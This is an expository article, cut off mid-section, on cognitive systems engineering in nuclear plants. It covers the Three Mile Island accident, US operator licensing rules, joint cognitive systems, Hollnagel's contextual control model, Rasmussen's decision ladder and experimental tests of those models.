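# Cognitive systems engineering and the roles of operators and automation in nuclear plants

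## What do licensed operators do, and where did cognitive systems engineering come from?

Cognitive systems engineering (CSE) is the study and design of people and machines as one system that does cognitive work, which means noticing that something has changed, working out why, and deciding what to do. Two psychologists, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, named the field in the early 1980s. Both were working on nuclear control rooms at the time, as was Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose research they drew on. The field has since spread to aviation, intensive care, spaceflight and software operations. The nuclear plant is its oldest case and a good one to learn from, because a small crew there controls a large and hazardous process that nobody can see directly. The crew has instruments, procedures and a great deal of automation. Automation here means any machine function that senses, analyses,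 decides or acts on the plant, from a simple level controller to an AI model.

### The plant and what it does by itself

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Uranium fuel in the core heats water, which pumps circulate through a closed circuit called the primary loop. A pressure of about 155 atmospheres keeps this water liquid at around 300 °C. In the steam generators, it flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them. The steam turns the turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generators as feedwater.

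The pressuriser, which matters for the accident described below, is a tall tank connected to the primary loop, with water in the bottom and steam on top. Heaters enlarge the steam cushion and water sprays shrink it, which keeps the pressure of the whole loop steady. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out.

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, some 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and around 1 per cent a few hours later. In a large reactor, the initial heat is close to 200 megawatts. The safety systems exist mostly to remove this heat. Emergency pumps inject water into the primary loop, auxiliary pumps feed the steam generators if the normal supply fails, and a thick containment building holds any radioactive material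 that escapes.

Much of this runs automatically. Controllers regulate the water level in the steam generators, the pressure in the pressuriser and the speed of the turbine. The reactor protection system measures each important quantity (pressure, temperature, coolant flow, the intensity of the chain reaction) through several independent channels, typically three or four. When readings from two channels for the same quantity cross a set limit, the system cuts the current that holds the control rods up, and the rods drop into the core. Engineers call this a trip. Related circuits start the emergency pumps. None of these actions needs an operator's approval, though an operator can always trip the reactor by hand before a limit is reached.

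At steady power, operators mostly do supervisory control, in which automation runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea from the 1960s onwards, at first for people controlling remote manipulators when the signal delay was too long to steer them by hand. He later divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. A reactor crew does all five, but the balance between them changes abruptly when something breaks.

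### The crew

Titles vary from plant to plant. In training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a shift consists of a shift manager, a unit supervisor, a shift technical advisor, unit operators and non-licensed operators. The unit operators, usually called reactor operators, work at the control boards. They move control rods, adjust the boron dissolved in the coolant (boron absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction), start and stop pumps, watch trends and answer alarms. The unit supervisor holds a senior licence and directs them. Non-licensed operators walk the plant, read local gauges and turn valves that nobody can operate from the control room. The shift technical advisor, a position that dates from the reforms after the Three Mile Island accident, supplies engineering expertise.

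Operators spend most of a shift following procedures to test standby equipment, make small power changes, or isolate a pump so that the maintenance crew can open it. When an alarm sounds, the operator silences it, reads it out and turns to the response procedure for that alarm, which lists likely causes and things to check. After a trip, the crew switches from the normal procedures to the emergency operating procedures. The supervisor reads each step aloud, an operator reports the value or takes the action, and the supervisor moves on to the next step or to a branch.

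Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly organized by event. The crew first had to decide what had happened, such as a broken pipe or a lost pump, and then find the matching procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Current procedures start from symptoms and have the crew monitor a handful of safety functions, such as whether the reaction has stopped and whether heat can be removed, whatever the cause. A correct diagnosis is now less urgent, but it is still needed to locate faults such as leaks.

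### What American law reserves to licensed people

*Operators' Licenses* (1987), the section of the Code of Federal Regulations generally known as Part 55, sets the rules for individuals and has been amended many times since. An operator holds a licence to manipulate a facility's controls. A senior operator may also direct the licensed activities of operators. For a reactor, "controls" means only apparatus whose manipulation directly affects its reactivity (a measure of how far the chain reaction is from holding steady) or power level. The drive that moves a control rod is therefore a control, but a drain pump in the turbine hall is not.

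An applicant must complete the company's training programme, pass a written examination and an operating test, and pass a medical examination, which a physician repeats every two years. During training, the applicant must also carry out at least five significant manipulations that affect reactivity or power, either on the plant or on a simulator that models it. Someone who fails can reapply two months after the first refusal, six months after the second, and two years after each later one. Students and trainees may handle the controls without a licence, but only under the direction and in the presence of a licence holder.

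Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, a licence covers only specified controls at one facility, so an operator who moves to a different plant cannot operate the controls there under the same licence. The holder cannot transfer the licence to anyone else, and it expires after six years. The regulations also require holders at power reactors to take part in drug and alcohol testing.

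A second set of rules, § 50.54(i) to (m), binds the company that runs the plant. Under paragraph (i), the company may let only licensed people and trainees manipulate the controls. Paragraph (j) allows unlicensed people to operate other equipment that can affect reactivity or power, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Paragraph (k), which the NRC's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) restates, requires an operator or senior operator at the controls at all times during operation. Paragraph (l) makes senior operators responsible for directing licensed work. Paragraph (m) sets minimum numbers for each shift. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators, and a senior operator must be in the control room throughout. Developers of new plants can apply for an exemption from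 those numbers, and the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* includes a question about the evidence they need.

The regulatory framework is changing. A newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations provides for "generally licensed reactor operators" at some plants. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) reported on a 553-page proposal that the NRC calls its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades.

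These definitions reserve handling the controls, and directing that work, for licensed operators. The examinations cover diagnosis as part of testing whether an applicant can operate the plant competently and safely. The definitions don't specify whether an operator's understanding of a fault should come from the operator's own reasoning, a colleague, a display or a computer. Countries have differed on the role a colleague should play. According to the National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988), the shift technical advisor in the United States offered expertise when the crew requested it, while the equivalent engineer in France was responsible for the safety decisions during an emergency. The Council found the contrast striking and wanted research on how to make the American position more effective.

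### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine tripped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a pressurised water reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Without feedwater, the steam generators removed less heat from the primary loop, so the pressure rose. The relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and about eight seconds into the event the protection system dropped the control rods. Up to this point the automation had worked as designed. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

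The panel had a lamp for that valve. It lit when the control system energised the solenoid that opens the valve, and it went out when the current stopped. The lamp therefore showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position, but the operators took the valve to be shut when the lamp went out.

There was other evidence that the valve was open. A sensor in the pipe beyond it showed a high temperature, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings there and discounted this one. The tank that collects the discharge overfilled and burst its safety disc, but its gauges were on a panel behind the main boards. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, trivial and serious ones mixed together, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. One operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the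 alarm panel away.

The decisive misreading was of the water level. About two minutes in, falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which began to refill the loop. The operators saw that the level in the pressuriser was high and still rising. In normal operation, that level is a fair measure of how much water the primary loop holds, because the rest of the loop is full and only the pressuriser has a free surface. A hole at the top of the pressuriser makes the measure unreliable. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed water towards the opening, so the level rose while the loop emptied. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel itself.

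The operators' training had also warned them strongly against letting the pressuriser fill completely with water, which engineers call going solid. Without its steam cushion, the loop has nothing to absorb a change in volume, so even a small change can cause a pressure surge that damages pipes. The operators therefore cut back the injection within a few minutes of its start. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water, and the crew shut them off to prevent damage. Water no longer covered the core, and it overheated. A supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a second valve in line with the faulty one, and the crew did so about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began. Roughly half the core melted. The containment held nearly all of the radioactive material, and the releases outside were small.

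The accident came to be blamed on "operator error", which is partly accurate. The core would almost certainly have survived if nobody had touched the injection pumps, and the presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that inappropriate operator action turned an incident into a serious accident. The commission also listed the factors behind that action: training, unclear procedures, the layout of the control room, and a failure to learn from earlier events.

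The last item is the strongest argument against the phrase. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer. The level in the pressuriser rose there too, and the operators cut back the injection. The consequences were minor because the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning that operators could make this mistake, but it did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. When separate crews with similar training and instruments take the same wrong step, replacing the individuals is unlikely to help much. The training, instruments and physics together made the error likely.

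Locking the operators out of the injection system might have helped during the first half hour at Three Mile Island, but the automation had no better information about the valve than the crew did. Without intervention, it would have kept pumping in water as water escaped, until someone found the leak. In other events, continued injection is itself the hazard and operators are right to reduce it. Someone has to be able to tell when injection should continue and when it should be reduced, and the operators at Three Mile Island could not do so with what they had.

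### From the accident to a field

Regulators and companies responded quickly with equipment and rules. Plants got direct indicators of relief valve position, instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling, and displays that gather the main safety readings in one place. The symptom-based procedures and the shift technical advisor date from the same years. The National Research Council regarded the adoption of a "systems approach" as the most fundamental change in training. In this method, which the industry took from the American military, trainers analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, train people to meet them, test them, and revise the course based on how they later perform at work.

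Nine years after the accident, the Council reported that almost no research had measured how effective the new rules on training, qualifications and staffing were. It saw no sound basis for judging whether an operator's performance is satisfactory, although the licensing examination assumes one. It doubted that the usual simulator exercises prepare people for unusual events, and suggested that training on unlikely sequences of events might prepare them better than rehearsing known accidents. It also asked whether the regulator should license crews as well as individuals, since crews handle emergencies.

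The most fundamental argument was over university degrees. After Three Mile Island, some people within the NRC wanted to make engineering degrees compulsory for senior control room staff. The intuitive case for this is that no training course can cover every way a plant can fail, so an operator has to fall back on general knowledge when the procedures run out. But the few laboratory studies the Council could find, by Duncan, Shepherd and Surgenor among others, showed no benefit from theoretical knowledge in diagnosing faults. Many operators also opposed the idea, and several who had taken degrees called the courses largely irrelevant to their work. The Council thought the experiments inconclusive because it was unclear what "theoretical knowledge" meant in them, and it added that the theory an operator needs differs from the theory an engineer uses for analysis. It still found it plausible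 that people who understand a plant better will diagnose it better, but it had no account of which understanding, and in what form, a person can use during a fault.

Work on that question had begun before the accident. At Risø, the Danish national laboratory founded for nuclear research, Jens Rasmussen had moved in the 1960s from studying the reliability of instruments to studying the people who read them. In 1974 he and Aage Jensen published a study of technicians who repaired electronic instruments while thinking aloud. The technicians seldom reasoned from how the particular instrument worked. They narrowed down the fault through a rapid series of simple checks, judging only whether each signal looked right. This is a sensible way to save effort for someone who repairs many kinds of instrument and can take a measurement with little effort, though it looks wasteful to a designer, since a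 few well-chosen measurements and some thought would do. Rasmussen concluded from such work that people choose among several ways of reasoning according to the task and the information within reach, so a designer who changes the information also changes the reasoning. His group went on to ask how to describe a whole plant, from its purposes down to its components, so that an operator could think about it at the right level.

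Faults are harder to handle in a reactor than in an instrument on a bench, because the reactor keeps running, the fault can spread or change while people look for it, and the crew must keep the core safe before anyone knows what is wrong. David Woods made this difference central to his account of fault handling. He joined the research centre of Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, in 1979, just after a doctorate on perception and attention, and stayed until 1988. In a 1982 report, he, Wise and Hanes evaluated concepts for the new safety displays. Emily Roth, also a psychologist, worked with him at Westinghouse on how operators reason through faults and how computer aids affect that reasoning. Computer screens were starting to replace walls of dials, and one early worry was that an operator who sees one screen at a time can get lost among hundreds. In 1984 Woods proposed the term "visual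 momentum" for how easily a person can move to a new screen and relate what it shows to what came before. To support it, he suggested overview displays, fixed landmarks and some overlap between successive views.

The third centre was Halden, a small town in Norway where an international project had operated a research reactor since the late 1950s. In the early 1980s the project set up a laboratory with a simulated plant and an experimental control room, and brought in operators from working plants to use new kinds of display to handle faults. Researchers there could put professional crews through the same rare emergency repeatedly, an opportunity that most studies of expert work lack.

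Hollnagel, who had worked in Rasmussen's group at Risø, and Woods gave the field its name in their 1983 paper *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*. They objected that research on people and machines had mostly stayed at the physical level, with questions such as whether an operator can reach a switch or read a dial, and that it treated the person and the machine as separate parts joined at an interface. They proposed to start from cognitive functions, and they defined a cognitive system as an adaptive one that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. On this view, an operator and a control system can together form a cognitive system, and should be studied and designed as a unit. Donald Norman had already brought the term "cognitive engineering" into use for applying psychology to the design of computer systems. Hollnagel and Woods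 wanted a separate name because they were changing the unit of analysis, though many researchers still use the two terms interchangeably.

According to the 1983 paper, operators carry a mental model of the machine, and the machine embodies its designers' picture of the operator. This idea closely fits Three Mile Island. The relief valve's lamp would have suited an operator who wanted to know whether the command had been sent, but the actual operators needed to know where the water was going. Each component of the circuit could pass its own test, so the mismatch would appear only to someone who examined the lamp and the valve together with what the operators needed to know. The paper proposed a way to do that but reported no trial of a control room designed this way, and the experiments came later.

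## What does it mean to treat operators and machines as one controller?

Hollnagel and Woods needed a definition that let them study a lamp, a valve and an operator together. In their founding paper, which a journal reprinted in 1999, they called the whole a cognitive system. Such a system pursues goals, plans from what it knows about itself and its surroundings, manipulates symbols, uses practical knowledge of the world and can view a problem in more than one way. The psychologist John Flach quotes the full definition in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*. Hollnagel and Woods thought that people obviously qualified, that machines potentially did, and that a person and a machine taken together certainly did.

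They loosened the definition in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005). *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of that book, quotes the new version, which describes a system that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" to reach "anti-entropic ends". Anti-entropic means keeping in order something that would otherwise drift into disorder, such as a reactor. The new version no longer mentions symbols, or explicitly mentions knowledge. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) quotes a still looser definition from a different page of the book, one that also leaves out learning from experience.

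An ordinary level controller opens a valve when the water level falls and closes it when the level rises, so it holds off disorder. But it never changes its rule, however badly the rule works. *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* (Hollnagel and Lind, 1982) makes the same point about thermostats. The controller is therefore a cognitive system only on the loosest wording of the definition.

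Cognitive systems engineering focuses on the joint cognitive system, which Sanderson summarizes as a cognitive system combined with another one, or with an object or rule that it uses in its work. An operator with a level controller is a joint cognitive system, and so are an operator with a paper procedure and two operators talking. Baxter points out in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011) that a person alone is not one.

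All these definitions describe what a system does, not what it is made of. This is useful when an operator switches a controller from manual to automatic. Different parts now do the work, but the job is still to keep the level between its limits, so an engineer can compare how well the plant does it before and after the switch without having to settle what goes on inside the operator's head. The drawback is that the category is very wide. Baxter counts most living organisms and even whole organisations as cognitive systems, so calling something a cognitive system explains nothing without saying what it controls and how.

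### Acting together

Hollnagel and Woods call it co-agency when people and machines act on a process together. They contrast it with interaction, in which the two, treated as separate, exchange messages across an interface. A designer who focuses on interaction tries to make the messages legible and quick. This helps, but the person and the machine can exchange messages well and still control the plant badly.

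In a paper on training pilots, published in Johnson's conference volume *Human Decision Making and Control* (2002), Naikar and Saunders use an invented accident to show how this can happen. The pilot of an F-111 strike aircraft starts a manoeuvre by hand without disengaging the autopilot. The aircraft resists because the autopilot is still holding its course, so the pilot pulls harder. The autopilot then disengages and sounds its warning tone, and with nothing opposing the pilot's pull, the aircraft lurches into a dangerous attitude and crashes. The autopilot worked as designed, and pulling harder is a natural response to a stiff control, but the two forces together created the danger.

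Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish two ways a machine can stand between a person and a process. It can amplify what the person can do, as a hand tool does (an embodiment relation), or it can interpret the process for the person (a hermeneutic relation). In the passages Bade quotes, they warn that an operator who relies on the machine's interpretation may come to know only the surface of the display, and that more sophisticated computers make this more likely. They want designers to aim for amplification.

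That distinction is less clear in a nuclear plant because nobody can see or touch the inside of a reactor. Every reading is an interpretation of some kind, and even a pressure gauge depends on an engineer's assumptions. It is more useful to ask how much of the interpretation the operator can check. At Three Mile Island, the crew could not check the relief valve's lamp against a direct measurement of the valve.

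Hollnagel still objects to the habit of treating people as components. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces it through the eighteenth-century physician La Mettrie, whose book *Man a Machine* made the comparison outright, to Newton's mechanics. Joint cognitive systems can resemble this habit because they also put the person inside a system with machines. However, the analyst is meant to start from the control of the process and ask what the person and machine contribute to it, instead of giving the person a fixed specification like a pump's.

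### Feedback, anticipation and a misleading water level

Hollnagel and Lind divide the control problem into three parts: a process, the disturbances that upset it, and a controller that monitors the process and acts on it to reach a goal. The controller can be a person, a machine or both. They treat a modern plant's operators, its automatic controls and the interface between them as one control system.

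A controller can work by feedback, acting on the difference between the reading and the goal, or by anticipation (feedforward), acting on what it expects to happen. With feedback, it can respond to events it didn't expect, but always late. Anticipation lets it act in time, but only if its model of the process is good enough to make predictions. Hollnagel and Lind cite a mathematical proof that a good controller needs a model of its environment, and add that this is fairly obvious without the proof.

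Controlling the water level in a steam generator at low power is a good test of both operators and machines. Water boils around the hot tubes, which fills the space around them with a mixture of water and steam bubbles. The level instrument reads a column of water in an outer ring, which connects at its base to the boiling region. When an operator adds cold feedwater, some of the bubbles collapse and the mixture takes up less room. Water flows in from the outer ring to fill the space, so the indicated level falls even though the steam generator now holds more water. Engineers call this shrink. The opposite effect, swell, temporarily raises the reading when the operator cuts the feedwater.

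A simple equation describes the indicated level after a step increase in feedwater:

$$y(t) = at - b\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

Here *y* is the change in level for each extra kilogram of water per second, and *t* is the time in seconds. The first term is the extra water slowly accumulating. The second is the shrink, which happens quickly and then levels off. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.06 millimetres per second, *b* = 10 millimetres and τ = 50 seconds, if the operator adds 10 kilograms per second, the level starts to fall at 1.4 millimetres per second. It reaches its lowest point, 34 millimetres down, after about a minute. It returns to its starting point after about two minutes and forty seconds, then keeps rising.

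Suppose the operator watches only the level. It is a little low, so the operator adds water, but the level drops. The operator adds more, and it drops again. A couple of minutes later, the level reading reflects all the added water at once and climbs fast. The operator cuts the feedwater, swell pushes the reading higher still, and the operator cuts further. The swings grow until the level reaches a limit at which the protection system triggers a shutdown. An automatic controller that reacts only to the level has the same problem. Engineers can make it respond more slowly, but then it is also slow to correct a real loss of water.

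An operator who knows about shrink makes a small change, expects the dip and waits. The effect is worst at low power, partly because the turbine supplies little steam to preheat the feedwater, so the water is colder.

The need for something besides the level reading reflects a general principle that the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby called the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Suppose *D* different disturbances can affect a process, the controller has *R* different responses, and under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can arise from at most *R* of the disturbances, so even the best controller leaves at least *D*/*R* outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, it leaves at least four. To hold the process to a single outcome, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

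The controller also has to know which response to use. A falling level can mean that steam is leaving faster than feedwater arrives, so the operator should add water, or that the operator has just added cold water and should wait. An operator who has only the level reading cannot tell these cases apart, and so lacks the necessary variety no matter how many valves are within reach. Comparing the feedwater flow with the steam flow would separate the two cases, but many flow meters measure a pressure difference that varies with the square of the flow. At 5 per cent of full flow, the signal is only a quarter of one per cent of its full value and is hard to read accurately.

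Hollnagel and Woods apply Ashby's law to the operator and machine together. In the passage Bade quotes, the machine's variety supplements the operator's, so the two can control the process better together. This is plausible, but the machine's variety is useful only if it corresponds to differences in the plant. Ashby's assumption that each disturbance needs its own response also often fails, in the operator's favour. One response, such as tripping the reactor, can deal with many disturbances, and the symptom-based procedures rely on this too.

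Control requires more than having enough responses. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who study safety management in nuclear power, list four conditions: a model of the system, the ability to observe it, the ability to influence it, and a way of ranking outcomes. The crew at Three Mile Island could influence the water in the core, but they lacked a model of the system and the ability to observe it.

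### The contextual control model

A person who knows about shrink can still end up chasing the reading when things go badly. Hollnagel's contextual control model, which he published in 1993, tries to account for this. It has four modes of control, and a crew can move between them. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, summarise the criteria that Hollnagel and Woods later gave for telling them apart:

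| Mode | Goals | Time, as it seems to the crew | Checking of results | Basis for choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

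During a reactor startup, a crew in the strategic mode might discuss the cold feedwater beforehand and decide to raise power in small steps. A crew in the tactical mode follows the startup procedure and checks each result. An operator in the opportunistic mode opens the feedwater valve because an alarm for low water level has just sounded. In the scrambled mode, the operator works the valve back and forth without waiting to see what each movement did.

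Time largely determines the mode. A crew needs time to evaluate what has happened, choose an action and carry it out, all before the situation changes. How much time the crew believes it has also matters. An operator who doesn't expect the dip sees a level heading for a trip and feels rushed, while one who expects it knows there are a couple of minutes to spare.

Predictability also affects timing. A crew that can predict the plant's behavior can prepare its next action in advance. Otherwise it has to wait for feedback, which may take minutes in a large, slow process.

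*Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (2001), by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, also describes a loop in the model. A wrong action in the scrambled mode uses up time and leaves the operator further from the goal, which makes panic more likely. After a right action, the operator is closer to the goal, feels less pressed and can begin to plan again. A crew can sometimes also gain time, for instance by holding power steady while it thinks.

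People plan and react simultaneously, so describing a crew as being in one mode at a time is crude. Hollnagel's later extended control model therefore has four control loops running in parallel. In the lowest loop, someone makes direct adjustments, such as moving a valve. The next three loops are for setting target values, monitoring progress against the plan, and choosing the goals. During a startup, an operator could be adjusting the feedwater while the supervisor considers whether to postpone the power increase.

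### Rasmussen's levels of behaviour and the decision ladder

Rasmussen instead explained why people act differently at different times by how familiar they are with the task. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and practised, like steering a car along a lane. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no rule that fits and reasons from an idea of how the plant works. The term "knowledge-based" is a little misleading, because operators know things at every level, but here it refers specifically to reasoning with a model.

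The same reading can serve all three. An operator trimming the steam generator level by hand follows the needle continuously. An operator responding to a low-level alarm turns to the matching procedure. An operator who reasons that the level is falling because bubbles have collapsed uses the reading as evidence about the water inside. The crew at Three Mile Island followed a rule when they cut the injection. Noticing that the rule no longer applied would have required knowledge-based reasoning, which is slow and effortful.

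Rasmussen's decision ladder maps the steps a full decision could take. A person notices that something needs attention, gathers observations and identifies the state of the plant. At the top of the ladder, they weigh the likely consequences against the goals. On the way down, they choose a target state, define the task, plan the steps and carry them out. Experts rarely go through every step. An operator who recognises a familiar alarm pattern can go straight from observing it to the task. Naikar and Saunders chose the ladder for analysing accidents because it has many possible starting points, allows shortcuts and imposes no fixed order. At each critical point in an accident, they ask whether the crew might have missed information, misdiagnosed the situation, put another goal first, or had difficulty planning what to do.

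Stanton and colleagues report Hollnagel's objection that we cannot assume an operator simply runs through Rasmussen's ladder again and again, and that models of this kind fail to explain how flexible people are. The ladder's shortcuts partly answer this objection, but a ladder that permits any order of steps cannot be used to predict which order a crew will take when something goes wrong. Hollnagel's model at least specifies the conditions that should change the order, especially time. Rasmussen's model is more useful for designing displays and aids because it identifies the step at which the operator needs help. He thought that a computer's results should arrive at the right step and in a form that suits the operator's strategy. In a passage quoted by Flach, he warned that if the designer guesses the strategy wrongly, the operator "may be worse off" than with the older equipment.

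### The operator as an information processor

Both accounts were reactions to the model that dominated psychology at the time, in which information enters through the senses and the person perceives it, holds it in a limited working memory, decides and responds. Hollnagel and Woods, as quoted by Bade, object mainly that this model describes people as responding to information when they actually look for it. For example, an operator who expects the level to dip looks at the flow meters before any alarm sounds. What operators see depends on what they were already thinking, so the process is a cycle with no natural first stage.

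Hollnagel and Woods also thought that the model leads to bad designs. A designer who pictures a person with limited capacity tends to offer a short menu of choices. They argued that this forces people to behave like automata and makes work easier only in the situations the designer anticipated.

Part of this criticism is too strong. Psychologists in the information-processing tradition have long studied expectation and attention, and their measurements of memory and reaction time help anyone deciding how many alarms a person can read in a minute. Hollnagel and Lind's argument against mechanistic descriptions of people also has a gap. They reasoned that if a person were only a complicated automaton, engineers could automate everything the person does, and that the continuing need for operators shows engineers can't. But operators may be necessary only because engineers don't yet know how to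 build a replacement. Engineers can automate a good deal more now than in 1982, and this hasn't settled whether the mechanistic description is right.

### Where does the controller end?

A theory that treats operators and machines as one controller has to specify what belongs to that controller. Hollnagel and Lind admitted that an analyst can tell the controller from the process only after stating the controller's goal. Baxter likewise says that the joint system's boundary depends on its purpose and on the focus of the analysis.

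Rasmussen, and later the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente, preferred to start with the plant being controlled. In their method, cognitive work analysis, the analyst uses Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy to describe the plant's purposes and physical constraints before considering any particular task, event or operator. An analysis that starts from tasks can cover only the events somebody thought of, but physical constraints such as the mass balance of water also hold during events nobody foresaw.

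Woods starts from a triad: agents, the tools and displays they use, and the world they act on. According to Sanderson, he holds that an analyst can't understand cognitive work by studying these separately and then combining the results. She also stresses that the two traditions share much of their history and theory, so the disagreement is about where analysis should begin and how much a separate description of the plant can explain.

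Rasmussen and Vicente have the better case on the physics, because the mass of water in a steam generator changes by the difference between what enters and what leaves, no matter who operates the valve. The automation is harder to classify. An operator supervising the level controller sees it as part of the system to be watched and sometimes overruled, while an engineer asking whether the plant maintains its water level sees it as part of what controls the plant. Both descriptions are correct, so a design team needs to decide which one it is using before writing display requirements.

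A movable boundary can also be abused. An investigator who draws it tightly around the crew at Three Mile Island will find operator error, while one who includes the manufacturer will also find the warning that never reached the crew. Hollnagel and Woods's rule is roughly to include whatever matters for control and can be influenced by the joint system. That helps with a valve or a procedure but is less decisive for the maintenance department, which the crew can influence only slowly or not at all during an emergency. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises current models of people and automation for mistakenly drawing the boundary around one person and one screen, when many real operations depend on several teams and many linked machines.

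### Can anyone measure the modes?

Stanton and colleagues described their experiment as the first independent test of the contextual control model. They had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network for about an hour. The teams had to meet changing demand while keeping pressures within limits. Some teams sat together, and others worked in separate rooms with video and telephone links. Half the teams used a realistic picture of the network, and the other half used a polygon whose shape showed how far the system was from its best state. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the model's control modes.

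Hollnagel had predicted that teams would mostly move between neighbouring modes rather than jump, for example, from strategic to scrambled. Of 280 recorded changes, 275 were between neighbours. Teams in the same room spent more time in the tactical mode than the separated teams with the polygon display. The separated teams with the realistic display spent more time in the scrambled mode than either group that shared a room.

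These results are encouraging, but weaker than the figure of 275 out of 280 suggests. A second researcher checked only three of the 24 tapes. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79, so the raters ordered the minutes similarly, but one could still have rated every minute a mode higher than the other. Anyone who grades a gradual change on a four-point scale will also tend to give neighbouring grades from one minute to the next, whether or not the modes are real. Three of the five exceptions were jumps from tactical to scrambled, which the researchers had allowed for when they stated their hypothesis. Three-quarters of the participants were students, with an hour of training on the task.

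Woltjer and colleagues studied professional airline crews in a full flight simulator. In one scenario, a bird strike destroyed one engine of a Boeing 747 and damaged two others. Two raters classified the control modes of nine crews, and the researchers compared these ratings with scores from industry experts, based on how many of the expected actions each crew took. Crews rated in higher control modes mostly scored higher. On the second approach to landing, the three crews rated at or near strategic all scored 75 per cent, while the two rated closest to scrambled scored 0 and 13 per cent. But while managing the engines, one crew in the opportunistic mode scored 57 per cent, the same as a crew rated mainly strategic.

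The researchers picked these nine crews out of twelve because their scores were near the top or bottom, which makes any relationship look cleaner than it would across all crews. They reported no statistical test, arguing that neither scale justified one, and they call the method descriptive. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because the raters inferred how much time a crew felt it had from the same behaviour they were classifying.

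Asking people directly avoids that problem but relies on self-report. In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 people play an air traffic control game over three sessions at four levels of difficulty. Questionnaires asked how much spare mental capacity the players felt they had and how they were making decisions. When tasks were harder, people felt they had less capacity and planned less. Experience had the opposite effect. Hollnagel's model implies this pattern, although both measures came from the same person's answers. More surprisingly, performance fell when people adopted a planning mode while feeling short of capacity. Strategic control is therefore not always the best mode, and an aid that pushes an overloaded operator to plan further ahead could do harm.

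### Does the theory predict anything?

In 1981, Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen at Risø sketched how an account of operators' work could become predictive. As Sanderson describes the method, an analyst starts from event reports, interviews and simulator recordings, and works up to a general description of what competent operators do. A designer can then work back down from that description, predicting how people should perform with a new tool and testing whether they do. She notes that the 1981 report did little of this prediction and testing, which could show the theory to be wrong.

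In the steam generator example, it is hard to find a prediction that only this theory makes. The theory implies that operators will stop chasing the reading if a display shows them where the level will be in three minutes, but a control engineer would expect the same from the equation, without the concept of joint cognitive systems. Hollnagel's model also implies that some operators given a second task will go back to chasing the reading even though they understand shrink. A psychologist who measures mental workload would expect that too. Hollnagel did not specify how many seconds separate the tactical mode from the opportunistic one.

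Hollnagel's claim about the loop is more distinctive. If he is right, one successful action should restore a crew's sense that it has time, and some of its planning, even if the workload stays the same. The teams on the gas network moved back towards planning 127 times, but Stanton and colleagues did not report whether a successful action came before each recovery.

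## How do operators monitor a plant and handle faults in practice?

In Hollnagel's model, how a crew works depends largely on how much time it thinks it has. A crew that notices a change early has more time, so it matters a lot how operators monitor the plant on an ordinary shift, before anything has obviously gone wrong. In the 1990s Roth and Vicente, with Randall Mumaw and Catherine Burns, studied this monitoring in working control rooms.

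A common assumption was that monitoring a healthy plant is a vigilance task: watching a quiet background for a rare signal, as a radar operator does. Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have shown that people get worse at such tasks within about half an hour. If plant monitoring were such a task, the obvious remedies would be more conspicuous alarms or automated monitoring.

The team observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants. One had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired instruments, and the other had a newer control room with slightly more computer equipment. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the work for a seminar, Roth describes what they saw as closer to problem solving than to vigilance. According to *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), the hard part is picking out the important findings from a great deal of noise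 and then following them up.

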